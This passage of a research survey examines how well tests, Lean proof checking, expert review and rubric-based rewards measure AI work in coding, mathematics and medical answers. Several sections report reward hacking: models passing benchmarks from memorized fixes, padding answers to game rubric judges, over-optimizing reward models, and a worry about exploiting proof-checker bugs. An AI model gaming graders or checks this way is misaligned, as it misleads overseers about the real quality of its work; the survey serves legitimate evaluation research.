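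A model can pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the detail that the real project had added it in about version 4.1. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce some original fixes or exact task details. If tests like these supplied the reward in training, a model that had memorized the fix would score higher than one that had found a different correct solution.

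OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken too. An automated audit with human supervision found problems in 27.4% of the tasks, and a separate review by engineers found them in 34.1%. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so they can still pass some of the broken tasks. Some of the tests are too weak rather than too strict and let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

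Both benchmarks took their tests from real pull requests. A developer writes those tests to confirm one change, so they may not suit a different solution to the same problem. Tests written specially for a benchmark can be much more reliable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a comparison in which an independent judge disputed 32.4% of the verdicts from SWE-bench Pro's tests, but only 1.4% of those from the handwritten tests of a benchmark called DeepSWE. Flawed tests are therefore a much better reason to have experts write and check the tests than to have experts decide whether code works.

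### Newer models

FrontierCode is the best recent measure of how well models meet maintainers' standards. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blocking, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that fails even one of them. Such a patch scores zero, and all other patches get a weighted score. Tests check how the code behaves, and a language model judges its style and design.

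In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on a revised version and 45.5% on a new edition with larger tasks and stricter criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on the new edition. Because no patch can score above 100%, Opus 5.5's average on the new edition means that at least 45.5% of its patches met every blocking criterion. The share is probably higher, because patches also lose points for lesser faults.

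The scores suggest that newer models have become better at meeting standards that ordinary tests do not check. However, Cognition, which sells a coding agent, chose hard tasks, so the scores do not show how models perform on routine work. Maintainers also wrote the criteria in advance instead of reviewing each patch, so a patch could meet every criterion and still contain something the maintainer would reject.

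*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, Claude and DeepSeek, using programs that look for security risks and code that is hard to maintain. The newer models solved more tasks, but on tasks that both models in a family solved, the newer model's code was not measurably better. Most differences on one of the quality measures were exactly zero, so the programs may have been too crude to detect the faults that maintainers notice in short patches.

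When a U.S. government order suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment and found that, in developers' own projects, access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 points, an effect that could easily be zero. However, more than nine in ten pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 appeared, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the study, the developer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually with no approval from anyone else. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether independent maintainers would be more likely to accept code from a higher-scoring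 model.

### Bad code that maintainers accept

Maintainers who review code can still approve patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 merged patches in which AI agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine produced no significant speedup or made the program slower. In 14, further tests showed that the patch changed the program's behavior in a way the pull request had not mentioned. In most cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old code, so they could not have shown that the patch helped.

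*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examines patches meant to tidy up code without changing what it does. Developers merged 73.5% of them, including many that introduced new faults an automatic checker can find. Some of those faults may be trivial, and many of the patches also removed old ones. Speed, by contrast, is hard to judge by reading code but easy to measure. If a maintainer believes a patch makes a program faster and a careful measurement shows that it doesn't, the measurement should take precedence.

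### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a patch much as a maintainer does, at a far lower cost. Shen and colleagues studied whether such reviews catch what tests miss by having three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stronger SWE-ABS tests and their own checks. The models could run code and write their own tests, and the researchers varied how much effort each model put into a review.

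| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

At high effort, an Opus review cost about 12 cents. Shen and colleagues estimate that about one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. At that rate, 1,000 such patches would include 833 correct ones and 167 wrong ones. Opus would accept about 786 of the correct patches and 76, or nearly half, of the wrong ones. The correct share of accepted patches would rise from 83% to 91%, which is a useful improvement.

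The reviews were more consistent than accurate. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it did not change any of its verdicts. Averaging repeated reviews by the same model would therefore do little to catch the patches it had missed.

Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, because the stronger tests may have been too strict, as OpenAI found with the original ones. A language model checked the problem reports and found that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, they did not require what the failed test was checking. When the researchers excluded those 32 patches, too few remained to establish that more effort helped. Opus also often seemed to rely on its memory of the original fix, and in those reviews it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in the others. This doesn't prove that memory caused the errors, since those patches may also have been harder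 to judge.

The experiment covers only part of what maintainers do. Shen and colleagues told the reviewers to reject a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a significant functional fault, and to treat style problems as feedback rather than grounds for rejection. The experiment therefore does not show whether a language model could apply a project's standards of quality. FrontierCode uses a language model to apply such standards, but a maintainer writes the criteria for each task.

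### Following code after the decision

Maintainers reject working code because they expect it to cause trouble later. To find out whether they are right, researchers would need to measure later bugs and maintenance work for both accepted and rejected code.

Ordinary project records can't provide this comparison, because rejected code never enters a project and so leaves no record of later maintenance. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares merged code from five AI agents and from people by how much maintenance it needed afterwards. Even for merged code, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that the choice of measure can decide whether agents' code appears to last. A line that nobody has changed for a year may be well written, or it may be part of a feature that nobody uses.

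An experiment could test whether code that maintainers reject for quality is harder to change later. Researchers would take patches that had passed good tests, some accepted by maintainers and some rejected for quality alone, and apply each to its own copy of the project. Developers who did not know the verdicts would then make the same later changes to every copy, and the researchers would record how long the work took and how many bugs it introduced. If the rejected code proved just as easy to change, the maintainers' objections would be largely a matter of taste, and it would be reasonable to judge patches by their tests. If changing it took longer or introduced more bugs, the tests would be missing a quality that affects later work.

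AI agents should make some of the later changes, because METR suggests that standards for documentation and readability may matter less to agents than to people. Several maintainers should also judge each patch, because maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged. If single verdicts are that unreliable, the accepted and rejected groups would both contain misclassified patches, and the experiment would understate the value of the maintainers' judgment.

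## Mathematics: correct answers, correct proofs and useful proofs

Proof checkers can verify mathematics without the gaps of a test suite. In early 2025, however, developers mostly trained models on mathematics with answer matching, a much cruder method that only compares the final answer with a reference answer.

### Right answers without proofs

By 2025, the best language models matched top human competitors on the AIME, an American competition that asks only for numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested 11 models on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. Two experts with olympiad experience graded each solution out of 7, using a marking scheme but also giving credit for sound approaches it didn't cover.

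The best model scored 12.6 out of 42, or 30%, and seven of the 11 scored 2 points or less. The models' responses almost always presented the problem as solved. Often they generalized from a pattern in a few small cases, which can be enough to pass an answer match but is not a proof. The olympiad problems were also harder than those in the AIME, so the change in grading explains only part of the drop.

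Training on final answers teaches models to put the answer in a box so that a program can find it, and many did so even when the problem asked only for a proof. One problem asked for every whole number with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers have it, then boxed only the number 2.

Petrov and colleagues also tried three language models as graders, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. The average score across the 11 models being graded was 4.6 points from the experts, 9.4 from o4-mini, 17.5 from Claude 3.7 and 18.7 from o3-mini. The highest score from o3-mini, 23.8, went to QwQ, whose proofs the experts had given 1.2. If those grades had been used as a training reward, they could have pushed a model toward simple, wrong proofs.

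These results were soon out of date. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's July 2025 announcement that a version of Gemini had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That November, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained to write proofs. A language model that had learned to grade proofs scored each whole proof, and the score was the reward. DeepSeek also trained a model to check that the faults the grader reported were real. A year later, AI was proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for generations.

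### What Lean guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean avoids the graders' mistakes, but writing a formal proof used to take a lot of effort. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

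Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, so people still have to check that the statement is the one they meant. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

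A mistake that makes a theorem false does little harm, since nobody can then prove it, but one that makes it too easy is worse. If the statement required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, the theorem would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

Some statements are far harder to inspect. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a formal statement that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Readers also need to check which theorem the code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. The Xena Project found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

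A formal proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the corrected proof.

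Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches between the written proof and the Lean version in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One lemma in the paper assumes four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They say the Lean check can't settle whether the paper's written argument is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who wants to reuse that lemma therefore still has to check it.

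### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a certain function, implies very precise estimates of how many primes lie below any given number. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper for people to read.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement rather than an altered version. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

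Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a spike in such bugs in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had never seen one do so unless asked to. Breitner responded with a new checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

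Expert reading did less well that day on another long proof. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI on a more general form of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. One draft can't show how often experts miss errors, but few people can hold 940 pages of argument in mind.

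### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month earlier, a machine-checked proof had contradicted what many specialists expected. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a certain kind of logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero.

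OpenAI's AI found a method that needs fewer. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives the main part of its running time:

2^(O(n × log log n ÷ √(log n)))

The fraction (log log n) ÷ √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no allowance for constant factors, it is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.66 for 2¹⁰⁰ variables, so the formula does not imply a practical speedup at ordinary sizes. The Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper's, but it is strong enough to refute the hypothesis.

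No one had ever proved the hypothesis. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as the stronger version of the hypothesis, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old draft on why people believed similar conjectures. One reason it lists is that many researchers had looked for faster methods and failed, though it includes the caveat that this is not mathematical evidence.

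Such beliefs are forecasts, and a valid proof overrides them no matter how many experts share them. Training a model on those experts' approval might have taught it to avoid the right answer. The checker's result should take precedence over expert opinion on whether a theorem is true.

Experts still had to work out what followed from the result. Fortnow pointed out that many results had assumed the hypothesis, and that they lose their support now that it has failed but are not thereby false. The new method also doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem, because converting that problem to 3-SAT adds too many variables. Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs, and Fortnow recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result.

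### Proofs that explain

A person can check every step of a proof and still not understand it. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that, as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours verifying a difficult manuscript line by line. When he began to present the details, his advisor stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He understood the result properly only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

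*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had "digested" them. A readable proof about an idealized fluid ranked first. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations ranked second; its strategy was clear, but the paper still needed work. The proof about the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis ranked last. All three had Lean versions, so a reward based only on Lean would have been the same for each.

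A version of the Riemann proof posted five days after the original has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checks of both versions, and Lean gives both the same verdict. At 50 lines to a page, the shorter one would still fill about 1,500 pages. Rubinstein also used AI to draft a guide for human readers. By November 22 the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove.

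Length also affects whether other people can build on a proof. The original Riemann proof was almost seven times as long as Mathlib, a library of about 2.5 million lines and nearly 300,000 theorems that mathematicians can use in new proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to translate mathematics into formal code, but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

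Whether a theorem was worth proving is harder to judge. Days before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) argued on Mastodon that solving that problem would not transform weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know how well their simulations work. Much of the problem's value lay in the methods people might develop while solving it. If an AI solution taught them little, the problem could stop leading to further advances.

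The argument is weaker for theorems with many consequences. Mathematicians have published many results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof of it would establish those results even if no one understood the proof.

### Asking authors to explain their work

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because of this gap between proving and understanding. Its *Explaining the New Policies* notes that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, each author may submit at most five papers, under their own name, and the organizers publish every submission. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

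Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author, visible on screen, explains the main ideas and why they matter. AI may help with the slides but can't give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

The videos may help reviewers ration their attention. STOC received 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. Watching one 25-minute video per paper would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, which is far less time than checking every proof would take.

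But a video tests how well the author explains a proof, and an important proof may come from someone who explains it badly. A confident speaker could also rehearse an explanation written by AI. STOC describes the rules as experiments, and it is too early to know whether they help the conference select better papers.

### Does training for correctness make reasoning harder to read?

In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded only correct answers, people with limited time found the solutions harder to evaluate. The researchers then rewarded solutions that a much smaller model could verify, and trained the smaller model to resist deliberately misleading ones. People judged the new solutions more accurately, but the model's accuracy improved less than it would have from training on correctness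 alone.

DeepSeek had a similar problem in January 2025 with R1-Zero, which it had trained with rewards for correct answers and a fixed format. The model's reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. Adding a reward for keeping to one language helped but slightly reduced performance.

Wen and colleagues found that a reward for correct answers misled people less than a reward for human approval did. Training for correctness can be safer than training a model to persuade and still make reasoning less readable than it was before.

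Evidence about the newest models is mostly anecdotal. Readers complained that OpenAI's October papers were badly written, although Fortnow points out that people write unclear proofs too. He thinks Claude may be worse than OpenAI's unreleased model at proving theorems but is better at writing them up. If so, skill at proving and clarity of writing can vary separately, but we can't tell from this comparison whether training on correctness caused the difference. The length of the original Riemann proof is also weak evidence, since a hard theorem may need a long first proof.

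People and AI can often simplify a correct proof later, as they did with the Riemann proof and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but no rewriting can make an argument for a false theorem correct, however clear it is. This is a reason to require correctness first and then reward clarity among the proofs that pass.

A verifier's result is authoritative only for the property it checks. Matching an answer against a reference can establish whether a number is right, and Lean can establish whether a stated theorem follows, but neither can determine which proof a student should read or which problem a mathematician should try next.

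## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the criteria

Training a model on verdicts from Lean, a proof checker, doesn't make those verdicts less reliable unless the model learns to exploit a bug in the checker. Training on a rubric's scores can make them less reliable because it changes the outputs being scored. The scores may then track quality less closely, or even rise as quality falls. Which of these happens depends on why the scores were imperfect before training.

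### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to get a high score is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and score are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. If the program could choose by quality, the best of 100 answers would on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical answer. Choosing by score gives an average gain of 0.8 × 2.5, or 2.0 standard deviations. Random error in the score reduces the gain by a fifth, but the chosen answer is still far better than a typical one.

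Choosing from more answers helps further. With 10,000 answers, the possible gain is 3.9 and the actual gain 3.1. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for a score that equals quality plus independent random error:

expected quality = average quality + share × (score − average score)

share = variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

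With a correlation of 0.8, the share is 0.64, so each extra point of score corresponds to 0.64 extra points of quality on average. The share is always above zero, so under these assumptions a higher score means higher expected quality.

The rule assumes that errors are normally distributed or small, so it can fail when there are rare, large errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the grader wrongly add ten points, where one point is a standard deviation of quality. Among 100 answers, the phrase appears only about 10% of the time, and the average gain in quality is about 1.8. Among 10,000 answers, about ten will contain the phrase and one of those will almost always score highest, so the gain falls to about 1.2.

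### When a higher score costs something else

Quality can also fall without any grading errors, if raising the score uses up something the score doesn't measure. In a made-up example, a rubric counts the useful points in a medical answer but not the reader's time and attention, and every 100 words use up 1.5 points' worth of these.

| Length in words | Rubric score | Cost to the reader | Value to the reader |
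|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 7 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 300 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 400 | 10 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 11 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| 600 | 12 | 9.0 | 3.0 |

If the model's current answers are 100 to 300 words long, the rubric ranks them exactly as readers would, so testing it on those answers would reveal no flaw. Training on the rubric then lengthens the answers to 600 words, which raises their score from 9 to 12 but lowers their value to readers from 4.5 to 3.0.

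This is similar to the teacher who neglects reasoning to raise test scores, except that the harm appears only after the answers pass a certain length. Gao and colleagues also use length as an example. A reward model trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

A rubric with random errors may therefore look worse before training than one that ignores length, yet be the better reward.

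### Experiments with a stand-in for people

According to Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Measuring how quickly that happens requires many quality ratings at every stage of training, and human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They had this "gold" model choose the better answer in about 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized a GPT-3 language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

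The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n. The constant α gives the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the losses build up.

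With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.0 when the program chooses from about 150 answers and drops to about 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the problem. A penalty for moving away from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model more than a smaller one did, though the researchers warned that a model that could deliberately manipulate its grader might not follow these curves.

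The main weakness of the experiment is that it used a gold model in place of human judges. It could not detect cases where people would have disliked answers that the gold model scored highly.

Some later methods train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They have the same problem, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's choices in place of people's. Correcting for length did not fix it and may have made it worse.

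Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. They found that the gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence that training allows and M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. If K grows well beyond log M, the model moves further from its starting point without a matching improvement, and the risk of exploiting the reward model rises. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a reward model again took the place of people.

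This is discouraging for anyone hoping to solve the problem with more expert comparisons, because each further improvement needs many times more of them.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

A rubric might seem safer than a reward model because its criteria are explicit. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on rubrics for medical and science questions, with 12,519 questions in the medical training set and 19,806 in the science set.

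Separate models were trained with a weak rubric judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but was not used in the training.

The researchers compared versions of the model 25 training steps apart. They looked at the criteria that the training judge credited in the later version but not in the earlier one, and calculated how many of those credits the panel considered wrong:

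exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

If the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 40, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 10 of that, the rate is 25%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
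| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

A difference of nine percentage points in agreement on medical answers before training was followed by a difference of more than 40 points in the exploitation rate at the end. With the weak judge, the exploitation rate for medical answers also rose by about 25 points in versions of Qwen2.5 with two and four times as many parameters.

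The rate covers only new credits, so 65% does not mean that most of the final score was undeserved. The rate could also rise without the model learning any new tricks, because once a model stops improving, the judge's random mistakes make up a larger share of new credits.

The panel's own scores are clearer evidence. They rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 for the medical model trained with the weak judge, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. On HealthBench, that model lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, while the model trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain.

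The panel can also be wrong. Measured against medical experts' verdicts on older GPT-4 answers, the strong judge had a macro F1 score of 80.2, and the panel's three models scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the new credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's score peaked. A developer could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it shows only whether the model is still getting better at meeting the rubric, not whether the rubric describes a good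 answer.

### Higher rubric scores, lower overall ratings

To test the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers to 500 questions before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it did not. A better judge of the criteria would not have fixed this, because the panel's own overall verdict reversed when the rubrics were removed.

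Without the rubrics, the panel rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics encouraged longer answers, since 90.2% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a warning or a piece of formatting, and only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain of any category, from 25.6% to 60.4%, but the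 panel's safety rating did not improve.

It is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, so a rubric can focus too much on what is missing. For example, when Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write medical rubrics, their template for a "pitfall" criterion began "Does not mention," so even a criterion about mistakes could describe an omission.

The trained model's longer answers contained more factual claims and more wrong ones. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, meeting more inclusion criteria was not associated with a higher proportion of wrong claims. Part of the loss of accuracy may therefore come from the model making more claims at about the same error rate. The additional errors still matter because a patient who acts on one wrong claim may be harmed even if the rest are correct.

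The reversal may also partly reflect the instructions the panel followed when it judged answers without the rubrics. The models on the panel scored conciseness, and they scored accuracy by the number of errors, which counts against long answers. They were also told to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they favor the untrained model's style, so a panel with different instructions might have found a smaller reversal.

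The reversal was weaker elsewhere. In science, the model trained with the strong judge won 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. When the researchers tested the medical model on HealthBench questions, its overall rating without rubrics fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02. HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller fall, even though they give more weight to avoiding faults, because the model hadn't been trained on them. The model's answers to these questions were also shorter, averaging 3,444 characters.

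Other researchers have since found the same reversal. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same small model on medical rubrics from the same collection. The trained model won only 10.6% of comparisons with its untrained version on similar questions, and 22.1% on HealthBench.

When the reward also included the share of the model's sentences that were both correct and necessary, its win rates were 68.0% and 74.1%. The original study had shown only that longer answers, inclusion criteria and lower ratings were correlated. Changing the reward reversed the result, which is much stronger evidence that the missing penalty was the cause. But the judge was GPT-5.4 with the same instructions as before, so the experiment does not test whether people would agree.

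Neither group asked doctors to compare the trained and untrained models. If three doctors each judged all 500 pairs, at four minutes per pair, the work would take about 100 hours in total.

### Research plans that experts preferred

Experts have made such a comparison in another field. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-30B, to plan research. One language model extracted a research goal and a rubric from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers, and another narrowed each rubric to ten items. Qwen3-30B received the goal and wrote a plan, which a frozen copy of it scored with the rubric.

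The plans soon grew much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalized plans over 750 words. The model could still reason at any length before writing a plan.

In the final test, 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the original and trained models' plans for 100 goals. Three experts compared the plans for each goal, with 45 minutes allowed for each comparison. The main question was how useful the plan would be to an average graduate student carrying it out. The table shows how often experts preferred the trained model.

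| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Tests the hypotheses soundly | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The overall figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so the preference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The average score rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10.

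The three experts all preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for two. This is close to what independent choices would produce. If each expert had a 70% chance of choosing the trained model on every goal, all three would choose it for about 34 goals in 100 and reject it for about three. The experts favored the trained model in general, but these figures are not evidence that they agreed about which of its plans were better. Ties may have slightly lowered the number of unanimous verdicts.

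Nobody carried out the plans. Expert opinion is a reasonable standard for a plan that a researcher will read and revise, but a thorough plan can look sound and still fail. Wen and colleagues also found that arguments about reading passages became more convincing without becoming more accurate, though their evaluators had three minutes instead of 45.

### Why the two results differ

The studies' findings are more alike than their overall results suggest. Both trained models covered more of what the rubric asked for but became less economical. The medical answers lost conciseness and relevance, and the research plans lost feasibility and clarity. The findings differ mainly in whether the added coverage made up for these losses.

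The word limit is probably part of the reason, because the model had to choose what to include in each plan. In the medical experiment, where answers could run to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the average length nearly tripled.

Rubric training can also shorten answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a model whose answers became 33% shorter while its rubric score on test questions rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The rubrics in that experiment had only four to nine criteria each and covered how well the model followed instructions. Criteria of that kind may do less to reward added facts.

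The amount of training also differed. Goel and colleagues used a stronger outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, to decide when to stop. After about step 120, the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's no longer rose with them, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. The experts judged a version from step 100. They might have liked a later version less, but they did not rate one. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the final version of their medical model.

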